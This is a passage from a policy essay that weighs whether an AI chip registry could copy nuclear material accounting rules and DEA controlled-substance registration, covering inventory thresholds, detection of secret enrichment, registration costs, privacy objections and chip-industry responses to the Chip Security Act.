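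The cause was a gap between two reporting thresholds. Licensees had to report transfers of one gram or more, but only those authorized to have more than 350 grams had to report their stock each year. A small laboratory that rarely sent or received material might have no reason to contact the database for a decade. Meanwhile, its material decayed or its staff used some of it, and new employees might not know the database existed. Since January 2009, anyone with at least one gram has had to report annually. If the report disagrees with the database's projection, the licensee has 30 days to resolve the discrepancy after the NRC points it out.

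The NRC said that these small holders' few grams did not appear to be a significant security problem, and justified the change by the need for reliable records. It considered thresholds between 1 and 350 grams but rejected them because any of them would have left some holders unchecked. A chip registry that recorded every sale but asked only the largest companies to confirm their stock would have the same weakness. Some of the small holders' chips would fail and others would change hands without a report, and the registrar would not find out until someone checked.

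### Counting items and measuring bulk

A nuclear site can account for its material in two ways. In item accounting, it tracks separate, identified objects by counting them. The regulations define an item as a discrete quantity or container that has a unique identity and recorded contents and is not being processed. Finished fuel assemblies and sealed cans of powder are both items. In bulk accounting, the site tracks loose material, such as powder, liquid or gas, by measuring it, with some error. The same uranium can move between the two systems. It arrives at a fuel plant in numbered cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, becomes bulk material when workers open the cylinders, and leaves in numbered fuel assemblies.

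Sites with the most dangerous material take inventory most often, but even six months would be a long time to overlook a theft of bomb material, so Category I sites run other tests between inventories. For material in process that someone could use directly in a bomb, a statistical test must have at least a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, the sudden loss of five "formula kilograms", the unit from the Category I formula.

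Sites check stored items by sampling. The sample must be large enough to give a 99% chance of detecting losses that total five formula kilograms across the plant. Suppose a vault contains 500 cans with one formula kilogram in each, and somebody has taken five. If staff check n cans at random, the probability that they miss all five thefts is roughly

(1 − n/500)^5

To keep the chance of failing to detect five missing cans to no more than 1%, inspectors must check about 300 cans. That much work is justified because five cans hold enough material for a bomb. A chip authority concerned only with large diversions could use a much smaller sample.

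The IAEA times its inspections according to how quickly someone could turn diverted material into a weapon. Baker gives the usual intervals as one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. A chip registry could schedule its counts the same way. If 2,800 diverted H100s can complete a prohibited run in eight days, an annual count will reveal the loss long after the run has finished. The count might still help investigators find out who was responsible, and it would stop the same chips from being used again.

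### How much uranium can go missing unnoticed

At the end of each inventory period, a bulk plant calculates its inventory difference, ID = (BI + A − R) − EI, in the same way as the cloud company in the earlier example. For uranium, the beginning inventory, additions, removals and ending inventory are each the sum of many measurements. The plant must therefore also estimate how far the result could be from zero through measurement error alone. This estimate is the standard error of the inventory difference, or SEID. If the errors in the four figures are independent, then

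SEID = √(σ_BI² + σ_A² + σ_R² + σ_EI²)

where each σ is the standard error of one of them.

A plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, which is Category III material, might begin the year with 500 kg of U-235, receive 1,500 kg, ship 1,500 kg and end with 500 kg. Its active inventory is the sum of these amounts, 4,000 kg, excluding any material that appears in more than one of them based on the same measurement. If the plant measures each amount with a standard error of 0.15%, the errors are 0.75, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75 kg, and the SEID is about 3.4 kg.

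The regulations limit this uncertainty. In Category III, twice the SEID must be less than 9 kg of U-235 or 0.25% of the active inventory, whichever is greater. For our plant, 0.25% is 10 kg, so the SEID must be under 5 kg. The plant's SEID is 3.4 kg, so it would still pass with somewhat less accurate instruments.

The NRC sets three alarm levels for Category III plants:

- A warning, when the difference reaches 1.7 × SEID + 500 grams. The company must investigate and document the probable cause.
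- A significant difference, at 3 × SEID. If a more extensive investigation cannot explain it, the plant will normally have to take its inventory again.
- A major difference, at the detection quantity minus 1.3 × SEID. The detection quantity is an amount of U-235 that the NRC sets for each site. If the difference remains unexplained, the plant must shut down, clean out its equipment and measure much of the material again.

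With the SEID at its limit of 5 kg, the warning comes at 9 kg and the significant alarm at 15 kg. A theft of exactly 15 kg during the year would have only a 50% chance of setting off the significant alarm, since measurement error is as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. A theft of 10 kg would set it off about 16% of the time. The 1.3 in the last formula gives the test the required 90% chance of detecting a loss equal to the detection quantity, because a normally distributed error exceeds −1.3 standard errors about 90% of the time.

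Losing track of 15 kilograms of U-235 is less alarming than it sounds if the uranium is enriched to only 4.5%. The U-235 would be spread through a third of a ton of metal, and nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching it much further. The rules allow far less uncertainty for Category I, where the SEID must stay below 0.1% of the active inventory. A plant with an active inventory of 100 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium would have to report an inventory difference of more than 300 grams.

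The NRC warns that a difference between the records and the physical inventory that falls within the margin of error, even a difference of zero, is not evidence that nothing has been stolen. A chip registry would avoid this problem because chips can be counted individually. It would not need the standard error, warning level or detection quantity that take up much of part 74. It could still copy the requirements for regular counts, a deadline for explaining any difference, and stronger measures when nobody can explain it.

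### Misuse when nothing is missing

Counting chips cannot reveal a prohibited training run on properly registered ones. Enrichment plants pose a similar problem. A plant licensed to make reactor fuel uses centrifuges to raise the share of U-235 from the natural 0.7% to around 5%. Baker points out that someone could rearrange the same centrifuges to make uranium for weapons.

The inventory formula would not necessarily reveal secret enrichment. Suppose the operators secretly bring in some natural uranium, run it through the centrifuges, and take away everything that comes out before the end of the year. None of this material is recorded as an addition or removal, and none is left to count in the ending inventory. All four terms of the formula are unchanged, so the inventory difference is still zero.

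Section 74.33 deals with this by requiring enrichment plants to detect unauthorized production as well as missing material. A plant must have a detection program that is independent of its production staff and gives "high assurance" of discovering any of these:

- production of uranium enriched to 10% or more, if it could amount to a Category II quantity within 370 days
- any production of uranium enriched to 20% or more
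- unauthorized production of low-enriched uranium

For uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, a Category II quantity is 10 kg of U-235. A plant producing 27 grams a day would reach that in 370 days, so the program has to be able to detect small but persistent misuse of the equipment. The operator must also inventory the uranium inside the running equipment at least every 65 days, without shutting it down, and complete a material balance for the whole plant at least every 370 days. The operator's accounts include natural and depleted uranium, which makes it harder to feed the centrifuges in secret.

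The requirement to detect secret enrichment is the closest precedent in the nuclear rules for detecting the misuse of declared chips. Centrifuges correspond to registered accelerators, and secret enrichment to a training run that nobody has approved. A similar rule for data centers could use the limits in MIRI's draft agreement and require a high assurance of detecting any run above 10^24 FLOP and any undeclared run above 10^22 FLOP. The team responsible for detection would not report to the researchers who train the models.

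AI training is harder to measure than enriched uranium. A laboratory can determine uranium's share of U-235 from a sample, but a permitted training run and a prohibited one may use the same chips, draw the same power and perform the same kinds of operations. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, and because most training is legal, regulators would still have to distinguish prohibited runs from permitted ones. The H100 already has counters that track how many operations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because they were designed for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Counters that resist tampering still need research and development.

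The precedent is also narrow, since section 74.33 applied to one company in the NRC's figures from about 2020. The rule relies on the company to detect its own violations. This is reasonable if the likely culprit is a group of employees, but an AI developer's management might itself order the prohibited run. For a data center, someone outside the company would therefore have to receive the detection team's raw data, or at least be able to check it.

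### A registry with serial numbers

The NRC's National Source Tracking System is closer to a chip registry than Part 74 is. It covers the more dangerous sealed radioactive sources, such as the cobalt-60 in some radiotherapy machines and the iridium-192 that inspectors use to find flaws in welds. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but they can kill or seriously injure people who handle them, and someone could use them in a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material.

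Manufacturers must give each of these sources a unique serial number. Licensees have until the end of the next business day to report that they have made, transferred, received, disassembled or disposed of one. The receiver has the same short deadline as the sender because it only has to identify the source, not measure loose material. Every January, each licensee compares the sources it has with those listed under its name and corrects any errors.

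Almost all of this would work for chips, which also have serial numbers and pass from owner to owner. A registrar could take the reporting rules from the source tracking system and add the separation of duties from part 74. These rules would be much simpler than those for a uranium plant and would still give the government a list of who had which chips.

A chip registrar would have to decide when to stop tracking old chips. A radioactive source eventually decays below the threshold for tracking, but an old chip can do as many calculations as it did when it was new. It becomes less important only because newer chips are faster and more numerous.

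The source tracking system also records which licensee has a source, not where the source is each day. A company that takes its own weld-testing equipment to a pipeline for a week does not have to report the trip as a transfer. The same rule for chips would let a cloud company move 5,000 accelerators from Ohio to one of its own data centers abroad without telling the registrar. A chip registry would therefore have to require a report whenever chips change sites, even when the owner stays the same.

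## The case for copying controlled-substance registration

Scott Alexander made the fullest case for the drug model in July 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten essay that likens Plan A's chip rules to those for Xanax and Adderall. He argues that a regulation can do harm directly, as a cocaine ban does to people who enjoy cocaine, and also through its enforcement, which for cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels. People who call Plan A a surveillance state worry about enforcement. Alexander replies that inspecting Xanax factories has had no such effects, and that chip factories would be even easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

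Alexander expects the direct harm to be small too. Chips might cost a few percent more, but the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so a 3% increase would cancel about one month's fall. Drug controls haven't made Xanax expensive, since a 30-day supply costs $14. They do burden doctors and patients, who fill out more forms, argue with pharmacists, miss prescriptions when something goes wrong, and suffer what he calls "occasional crippling shortages."

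In the essay, Alexander estimates that Plan A would, overall, move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. These figures are guesses. A footnote lists three separate guesses: the 40th to the 75th from Alexander himself, the 20th to the 95th from a chip expert, and the 60th to the 97th from Claude Fable, an AI model. The essay's estimate is more pessimistic than Alexander's own, and the three guesses differ most on how burdensome regulation is today.

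The drug precedent supports Plan A's registry more than its off switches or mutual inspections. The DEA can't disable drugs remotely, and its registration system doesn't include Chinese inspections of American drug factories.

### A closed system

The drug rules create a closed system of distribution, in which every lawful sale is from one registrant to another until the drug reaches a patient. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), registrants must keep complete transaction records and detailed inventories, and file periodic reports.

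A closed system makes some violations easier to prove. If police find 10,000 oxycodone tablets in an unregistered dealer's garage, they don't need to learn which factory made them or who diverted them, because the dealer had no right to have them. A similar chip law could make it an offense to hold unregistered accelerators, so prosecutors could charge someone holding 2,000 of them without first tracing the chips through three resellers.

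eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* lists eleven kinds of registration, including manufacturing, importing, distributing, dispensing and research. A company that does several of these things generally needs several registrations, although a manufacturer may distribute the drugs it is registered to make. A company also needs a separate registration for each principal place of business where it handles the drugs, and each site keeps its own records and inventory. If a pharmacy chain moves stock from Toledo to Cleveland, both stores must record the transfer even though the owner hasn't changed.

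A chip registry with this rule would cover moves within one company, which the NRC's source tracking system doesn't follow. A cloud company that sent chips to its own data center abroad would also need to register as an exporter.

The statute's drug registration requirement, as reproduced by FindLaw, exempts registrants' employees, carriers and warehouse operators acting in the ordinary course of business, and "ultimate users," who are mainly patients. The seller chooses the carrier and usually has to report any loss in transit. A warehouse can lose its exemption if it ships drugs directly to other registered sites instead of returning them to the site that sent them. The same test would help a chip registrar tell a storage company from a reseller.

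The drug rules also exempt a parent company from registering if it doesn't handle drugs itself. Copying that exemption would be a mistake in a registry meant to catch smuggling, because a shell company could register honestly as the holder of 5,000 chips without revealing who controlled it. BIS already expects exporters to look into a buyer's ultimate owner, and a chip registry should keep that requirement.

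The law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone and Adderall, also have a high potential for abuse but have accepted medical uses. The risk declines from there to Schedule V, which includes some cough medicines containing codeine. When the DEA adds a drug to a schedule, every registrant that has the drug and must keep records has to inventory its stock on the day the rule takes effect. A chip authority could require the same whenever it added a model to its list of controlled chips.

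A registry could sort chips into tiers by performance, but designers would have a reason to keep new models just below a boundary, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800 after the first American export limits. Chemists try something similar by slightly altering banned drugs, so the Controlled Substances Act also covers "analogues," unlisted substances that resemble those in Schedules I and II. This solution would be hard to copy for chips because a slightly slower chip has nearly all the legitimate uses of a faster one, while an analogue has no accepted medical use.

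### One bottle of Adderall

Before anyone makes the amphetamine for a bottle of Adderall, the DEA decides how much amphetamine the whole country may produce that year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregate production quotas* requires this amount to cover estimated medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, as well as exports and reserve stocks. The DEA considers manufacturers' sales and other disposals in the current year and the two before it, along with trends in demand. It then gives each manufacturer a quota, and the quotas together may not exceed the national total.

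The manufacturer must keep the amphetamine and the finished tablets in a safe, a steel cabinet or a vault. A new vault must have walls of at least 8 inches of reinforced concrete, or something equally strong, and a door that can withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry and 20 man-hours of attempts to manipulate the lock.

A distributor then orders the bottle. For Schedule I and II drugs, it must use DEA Form 222 or an electronic equivalent. Under an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, only people registered to handle or export these drugs may use either one. Under the rule that allowed electronic orders (DEA, 2005), the buyer signs with a digital certificate from an authority the agency runs, and unregistered buyers can't get one. Chip buyers could sign orders the same way, and the sale could update the registry at once.

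A trucking company can carry the bottle to the distributor without registering. The manufacturer and the distributor both report the sale to ARCOS, the DEA's database of drug transactions. eCFR's *Records and Reports of Registrants* normally requires these reports every quarter, by the 15th of the month after the quarter ends. Companies that report to ARCOS must also report their year-end stocks by January 15.

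Next, a pharmacy in Dayton orders the bottle from the distributor. The distributor must have a system for identifying suspicious orders, which include those that are unusually large, unusually frequent, or substantially different from the normal pattern. It must tell the local DEA office when it discovers one. The regulation sets no numerical limit. Under the same rule, a chip seller would probably have to report an order for 2,000 accelerators from a university that usually bought 64.

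A distributor can't recognize every suspicious customer from its own sales, because a pharmacy might buy a normal amount from each of five suppliers. The U.S. Code therefore requires the government to tell manufacturers and distributors, at least quarterly, how many suppliers a pharmacy has. Chip sellers would need the same kind of information to notice a buyer who had split an order for 10,000 accelerators among ten resellers.

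The distributor reports its sale to ARCOS, but the pharmacy doesn't report its purchase. DEA's *ARCOS Reporting* explains that only manufacturers, distributors and reverse distributors, which handle returned or unwanted drugs, file reports. Other registrants appear in those reports only as the other party to a transaction. The DEA therefore can't check the distributor's report against one from the pharmacy, but it can inspect the pharmacy's records, which the pharmacy must keep for at least two years. A chip registry should require data centers, as well as sellers, to report each purchase, since there would be far fewer data centers than pharmacies.

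The DEA can't follow our bottle through ARCOS either, because the reports use the National Drug Code, which identifies the manufacturer, product and package size but not the individual bottle. The DEA can see that the distributor sent 50 bottles of this kind to Dayton. A chip registry could record which 50 chips went there.

A doctor prescribes 60 tablets to a patient, and the pharmacist takes them from the bottle. The doctor must be registered, but federal law generally doesn't require her to keep records of what she prescribes. If the pharmacy keeps electronic prescription records, it must be able to sort them by prescriber, patient, drug and date. ARCOS doesn't contain the patient's name. The database Alexander mentions, which lets doctors look up a patient's prescriptions for controlled substances, is a state system.

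The pharmacy still has 40 tablets, which it must include in an inventory at least every two years. eCFR's *Inventory requirements* requires an exact count of an opened bottle if the drug is in Schedule I or II. An estimate is enough for the other schedules, unless the container holds more than 1,000 tablets or capsules. The pharmacy must also record what it receives and dispenses, but eCFR's *General requirements for continuing records* doesn't require a "perpetual inventory", a running total of what should be on the shelf. If somebody steals tablets, the pharmacy must notify the DEA within one business day of discovering the theft.

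The patient can take the remaining 60 tablets home without registering or counting them. If she doesn't finish them, she may give the rest to an authorized collector for destruction.

The DEA can suspend or revoke the registration of a company that breaks the rules, but the agency has the burden of proof at a hearing. A registrant that sells its business can't simply pass on its registration. It must normally give the DEA 14 days' notice, and on the day of the transfer the parties take a complete inventory, which serves as the seller's final count and the buyer's first. The same notice and inventory requirements would be good rules for a bankrupt AI company selling its data center.

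A pharmacy that loses its registration has to stop selling controlled drugs, and even if it ignored the order, it would soon run out because no lawful supplier could restock it. But a data center that lost its registration could keep running for years on the chips it already had. To make revocation effective, the chip authority would need the power to disconnect or remove those chips, possibly while thousands of innocent customers were depending on them.

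### The same journey for a chip

| Drug chain | Chip chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the active ingredient | Fabricator, such as TSMC | Most advanced chips come from abroad, so American registration might begin with the importer |
| Company that owns the brand | Chip designer, such as Nvidia | A designer may sell chips without ever handling them |
| Repackager | Server maker | The server maker adds other parts and may put eight chips in one machine |
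| Distributor | Distributor or reseller | Chips can return to the market after years of use |
| Pharmacy or hospital | Data center | The data center keeps the chips while customers use them |
| Patient | Cloud customer, or someone using a finished AI model | A cloud customer may use thousands of chips without possessing any |

The chip designer is the hardest company to fit into this model. Drug registration covers only those who manufacture, distribute or otherwise deal in the drugs, so a literal copy might leave out a designer whose chips go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a server maker. That would be a serious omission, because the designer knows how many chips it ordered, their serial numbers and who bought them, and so can provide a useful check on everyone else's reports. A chip law should therefore name designers explicitly.

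The server maker fits the drug model more easily, because companies that repackage or relabel drugs already report to ARCOS as manufacturers. If a server maker received 8,000 chips and shipped 1,000 servers with eight in each, the registrar could match the two figures. The registrar would also need a record of which chips were in which server. Otherwise, somebody could replace the chips with older ones during a repair without changing the number of servers.

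A data center is more like a hospital than a pharmacy, since its customers use the chips without taking them away. But unlike a hospital's drugs, chips are not used up. Ten customers can use the same accelerator in one day, and it will still be there for the next inventory. The transfer records would show none of this use.

### Who is the patient?

If cloud customers are treated like patients, who don't register for controlled substances, they wouldn't need to register either. The registry would then cover only chipmakers, sellers and data centers, which would keep it fairly small. It could still catch most smuggling, because a customer who rents a chip can't ship it elsewhere. But it would not show which Chinese firms were renting Nvidia chips abroad, or which customer was behind a prohibited training run.

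This version of the comparison also leaves out the doctor. A patient doesn't need a license to have Adderall because a registered practitioner has decided that she should have this drug in this amount, but nobody makes a comparable decision for a cloud customer. Letting anyone rent 20,000 accelerators without explaining why would be like letting pharmacies sell Adderall over the counter in any quantity.

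The cloud company could do part of the doctor's job by checking the identity and purpose of anyone who wants a large cluster. The drug rules already put extra duties on some suppliers that serve customers remotely. A pharmacy that sells controlled drugs over the internet needs special authorization from the DEA. It must notify the agency and state pharmacy boards 30 days in advance, and list its web addresses and the doctors who work with it. Similar rules for cloud companies would give the authorities some information about remote users without requiring every user to register.

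The drug regime's rules for researchers are a closer match for large chip customers. A scientist who wants to study a Schedule I drug must register as a researcher and get a research protocol approved. Under the eCFR, the scientist needs further approval to obtain more of the drug than the protocol allows or to go beyond the research it describes. An AI developer could likewise register, describe a planned training run, and ask again before making it larger. Someone who asks the finished model a question would be the equivalent of a patient and would have no duties.

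The number of customers who would have to register depends on the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about an H100, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 5,600 chip-hours. A university group could use that much by renting 64 chips for less than four days, so MIRI's lower limit would affect many ordinary researchers. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which very few developers would need. It would be sensible to exempt small customers, as the controlled-substance system exempts patients, and to register large ones, as it registers researchers. The threshold should apply to a customer's total use across all cloud companies. Otherwise, a developer could split a large run among several of them.

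### What registration costs

The $14 price that Astral Codex Ten gives for Xanax shows that a controlled drug can be cheap, but not how much the controls add to the price. Estimating that would require comparing Xanax with a similar uncontrolled drug, or looking at how prices changed when the DEA moved a drug into a stricter schedule.

Xanax is also an easy case. It belongs to Schedule IV and avoids several of the rules that apply to Adderall.

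| Rule | Adderall (Schedule II) | Xanax (Schedule IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, transaction records and suspicious-order reports | Yes | Yes |
| National production quota | Yes | No |
| Official order form | Yes | No |
| Sales reports to ARCOS | Yes | No |
| Opened bottle at a pharmacy's inventory | Exact count | Estimate, if it holds no more than 1,000 tablets |
| Storage by manufacturers and distributors | Safe, steel cabinet or vault | The same, or a secure cage or building |

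A chip registry has to record every sale, so it would resemble the rules for Adderall more than those for Xanax. Alexander's best evidence that controls are cheap is the price of Xanax, but the DEA doesn't track Xanax sales the way a chip registrar would need to track chip sales. His argument may still be right, but the price of Xanax isn't enough to establish it.

Drug registration fees would be low for a chip company. A drug manufacturer pays $3,699 a year for each registration, a distributor $1,850, and a pharmacy or doctor $888 for three years. At the manufacturer's rate, a cloud company registering ten data centers would pay about $37,000 a year, less than the $40,000 that Alexander gives as the price of one H100. The total is large when there are many registrants. If all 1.9 million medical practitioners paid the standard $296 a year, they would pay about $560 million, though the true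 amount is lower because some government employees are exempt.

The official estimates of paperwork are also low. DEA's *Reporting Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2023) counts 37,047 detailed loss reports in 2018, and DEA's *Theft/Loss Reporting Online (TLR)* estimates that each takes an average of 30 minutes. That comes to about 18,500 hours, roughly the annual work of nine full-time employees. But while half an hour may be enough to fill out the form, it can hardly cover an investigation that takes weeks. When DEA proposed a 15-day deadline for the reports, the American Pharmacists Association objected that this was too little time to complete the documents and investigations, and DEA allowed 45 days instead.

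Neither the fees nor the reporting estimate covers the cost of vaults, inventories or systems that flag suspicious orders. Physical security and inventories would cost less for chips, because large data centers already have guards and locked doors, and software can read the identity of a working chip without anyone opening the server. Screening customers could cost more, because a cloud company that had to check its customers' plans for every large training run would need staff who understood AI development. Customers would also lose time waiting for an answer.

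Shortages are the most serious drawback that Alexander concedes. A production quota could cause one if the DEA underestimates demand and sets the national total too low. Even when the total is adequate, a shortage can occur if one manufacturer has a breakdown and its competitors have already used up their quotas. The DEA can raise a quota at any time, but manufacturers need time to produce more. Congress clearly knew of the risk, because the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, lets the agency set quotas in terms of finished tablets or other dosage forms if this will help avoid shortages, overproduction or diversion.

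Quotas don't explain every shortage. During the Adderall shortage that began in 2022, the DEA and the Food and Drug Administration said in a joint letter that amphetamine manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their quota for that year. This is evidence that the national quota wasn't too low, although some manufacturers' shares could still have been too small. The figure comes partly from the DEA, which sets the quotas and so has an interest in defending them.

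A chip registry could avoid this risk by leaving quotas out, since registration, sales reports and inventories would work without them. The drug method would be a poor guide for setting chip quotas because demand for chips can grow so quickly. If companies bought 1 million chips in the first year, 2 million in the second and 4 million in the third, the average would be about 2.3 million, but another doubling would bring demand to 8 million in the fourth. A regulator could allow for the trend, as the DEA does, but slightly underestimating growth would still leave buyers hundreds of thousands of chips short.

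The cost of enforcement depends heavily on whether cloud customers must register. The DEA registers at least 2,700 practitioners for each of its diversion investigators. A registry limited to chipmakers, sellers and large data centers would need far fewer inspectors to visit everyone regularly. If it also included every student who rented a chip for an afternoon, inspectors would probably never visit most registrants.

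## The case against a chip registry on either model

Some opponents of a chip registry would object even if registration cost nothing, because they do not trust a government with the list. Others think the registry would be ineffective, or that chip companies would lose customers because of it.

### From data centers to home computers

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay replying to the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, argues that a state rarely demands detailed records of something and then leaves it alone, and predicts that a government that insists on knowing everything about a field will end up demanding control of it. A list of owners would certainly make chips easier to ration or confiscate.

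The nuclear regime offers some support for this worry, since the NRC extended annual reporting to the smallest holders to keep its records accurate rather than to improve security. A well-meaning chip registrar could lower its threshold for the same reason.

Cheaper hardware could widen a registry without any change in the law. MIRI's price for sixteen H100s works out to about $31,000 each. If the price of computing power keeps falling by 30% a year, the rate Alexander uses, the same power will cost about $5,200 after five years and $900 after ten. By then, a law that covered every chip as fast as an H100 would cover a good home computer. Chipmakers would also sell models just under the limit, which would tempt the regulator to lower it.

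People already disagree about where the Chip Security Act draws this line. The proposed language would cover some high-end consumer graphics processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Supporters reply that they always meant the bill only for data center chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

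The bill could also lead to stronger controls. CSIS describes a second phase in which the Departments of Commerce and Defense would study further features, such as tamper protection or a way to slow chips down, and could require them within two years. A group that supports the bill quotes text stating that nothing in it requires a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) or any other feature that hinders a chip, so the two accounts may describe different drafts. But one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, already wants to go further. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that, before Congress had passed the first bill, he announced plans to propose licenses for operating advanced processors, each of which would have to verify its license before going online.

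Legislators could guard against some of this. They could define controlled chips relative to the fastest on sale, so that older chips drop out, or set the threshold as a share of the world's computing power, as Plan A does. They could give the registry an expiry date and forbid officials to use it for anything but its original purpose. A later legislature could repeal these protections, but it could also create a registry if none existed.

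The liberty objection is much weaker against a register of large data centers than against MIRI's limit of sixteen chips or Plan A's fallback of rationing or redesigning consumer chips. Officials can already see most large data centers in satellite images, so a register would give them fairly little new information about whom they could coerce. A list of everyone with a fast computer at home would give them much more.

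A government that could switch off its opponents' computers might use that power to stay in office permanently. Plan A's supporters have to answer this objection because they want off switches on AI chips. A registry of chip holders and locations doesn't need off switches.

### Electricity users don't need inspectors

In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. A regulator can make sure that a power plant's uranium stays in the plant without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. But the same AI chip can predict protein structures, edit video or train a prohibited model, and a regulator can't tell which it is doing without learning about the user's work.

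Opponents argue that no known technical method stops only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. Shavit tried to design one using snapshots of training runs. The evidence so far favors the opponents, since both Scher and Thiergart and Ansari found that methods for checking training are still unproven.

Drug registration doesn't solve this problem either. A large cloud customer can do far more harm than a patient with a bottle of tablets, so a regulator has a much better reason to ask what the customer is doing.

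This argument is stronger against a registry meant to police AI training than against one meant to catch smugglers. Governments often register goods that have many uses. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than jetliners and pickup trucks do. Nvidia meant that chips need no special controls, but governments register both without monitoring what each passenger or driver does. A chip registry could similarly record that a company in Ohio has 8,800 chips without recording what its customers compute.

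Even for training, a regulator could learn something from bills alone. A cloud company knows which customers have paid for enough chip-hours for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator would have to question only a handful of them. With a limit of 10^22 FLOP, it would also have to question university groups, many of which would turn out to be running finished models rather than training new ones. The loss of privacy therefore depends heavily on how low the training limit is.

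### Someone has to decide what a discrepancy means

Suppose a data center comes up forty chips short, and its manager blames an unrecorded repair shipment. An inspector could let a smuggler go by accepting that explanation, or close a company over a clerical error by rejecting it. The count doesn't show whether the manager is telling the truth, and the officials who must decide may prefer one of the answers. Regulators can become too deferential to the companies they oversee, and a president who has staked his reputation on an agreement may not want to hear that the other side is cheating. Plan A describes several hypothetical failures in which the monitoring works but officials explain away the results.

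Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, show how long such doubts can last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee in December 2026 that he had learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in the summer of 2025. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had been checking shipments to Megaspeed and began to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want it to see all the boxes. At the hearing, Huang said Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department was still investigating, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

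Nvidia also had a commercial reason to give a large customer the benefit of the doubt. A public inspector wouldn't have that reason but can come under political pressure.

Rules made in advance can remove individual discretion from some of these decisions, as the NRC's alarm levels do for uranium plants. A chip law could suspend deliveries to any holder that refused to open its boxes or left a missing chip unexplained for thirty days. Refusal would then have consequences even if no one could prove smuggling. Officials would still have to judge explanations, but they already do this in tax audits and bank inspections, and they would judge no better without records.

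### What the chip industry says

Chip companies have aimed their public objections at location verification and remote controls rather than at a list of owners. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 Nvidia post, chief security officer David Reber Jr. argues that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that gave the US government a way to read protected messages and in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber accepts monitoring software that customers know about and control.

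The post is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act because the act would not mandate a kill switch, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) pointed out.

Trade associations object to location verification too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature could make chips less secure. TechNet, another trade group, points out that some data centers deliberately have little or no connection to outside networks, so their chips couldn't keep answering a distant server. It also expects foreign governments to see the checks as American surveillance of their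 data centers, even if nobody reads any data. They might then demand local alternatives or buy from Chinese companies. TechNet does not estimate how many sales would be lost.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers most of these points in *The Chip Security Act*. It says a software update could locate a chip to within about 50 miles, but couldn't see what the chip was computing or slow the chip down. The companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centers without outside connections could use on-site audits or inventories instead.

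Some evidence suggests that tracking is practical. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two sources who say Google already tracks its own AI chips for security. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply with the bill, but Infobae notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Some companies support the bill, including GeoComply, which told NBC News that better location verification would be a straightforward win for American security. GeoComply works in location tracking, so it also has a commercial interest.

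On competitiveness, the CAIS Action Fund argues that a government unable to track chips will restrict exports to whole regions instead. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Nvidia had warned in July that this proposal could have "a material impact on our business," according to The Standard. Tracking may well cost Nvidia less than losing those sales, but the department might not relax its restrictions in return.

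Foreign governments may also be less hostile than TechNet expects. Bloomberg found Gigabyte servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, and Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips. He is only one minister, and he might still object to giving Washington the same information.

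Nvidia has changed its position on chip diversion. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In early October 2026 the company called the known diversion insignificant. At the December hearing, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and called for industry and government to work together.

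### Tracking some chips without listing them all

Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. Nvidia would make the results available for BIS audits and continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. These measures would verify the chips of some high-risk customers without a government register of every holder.

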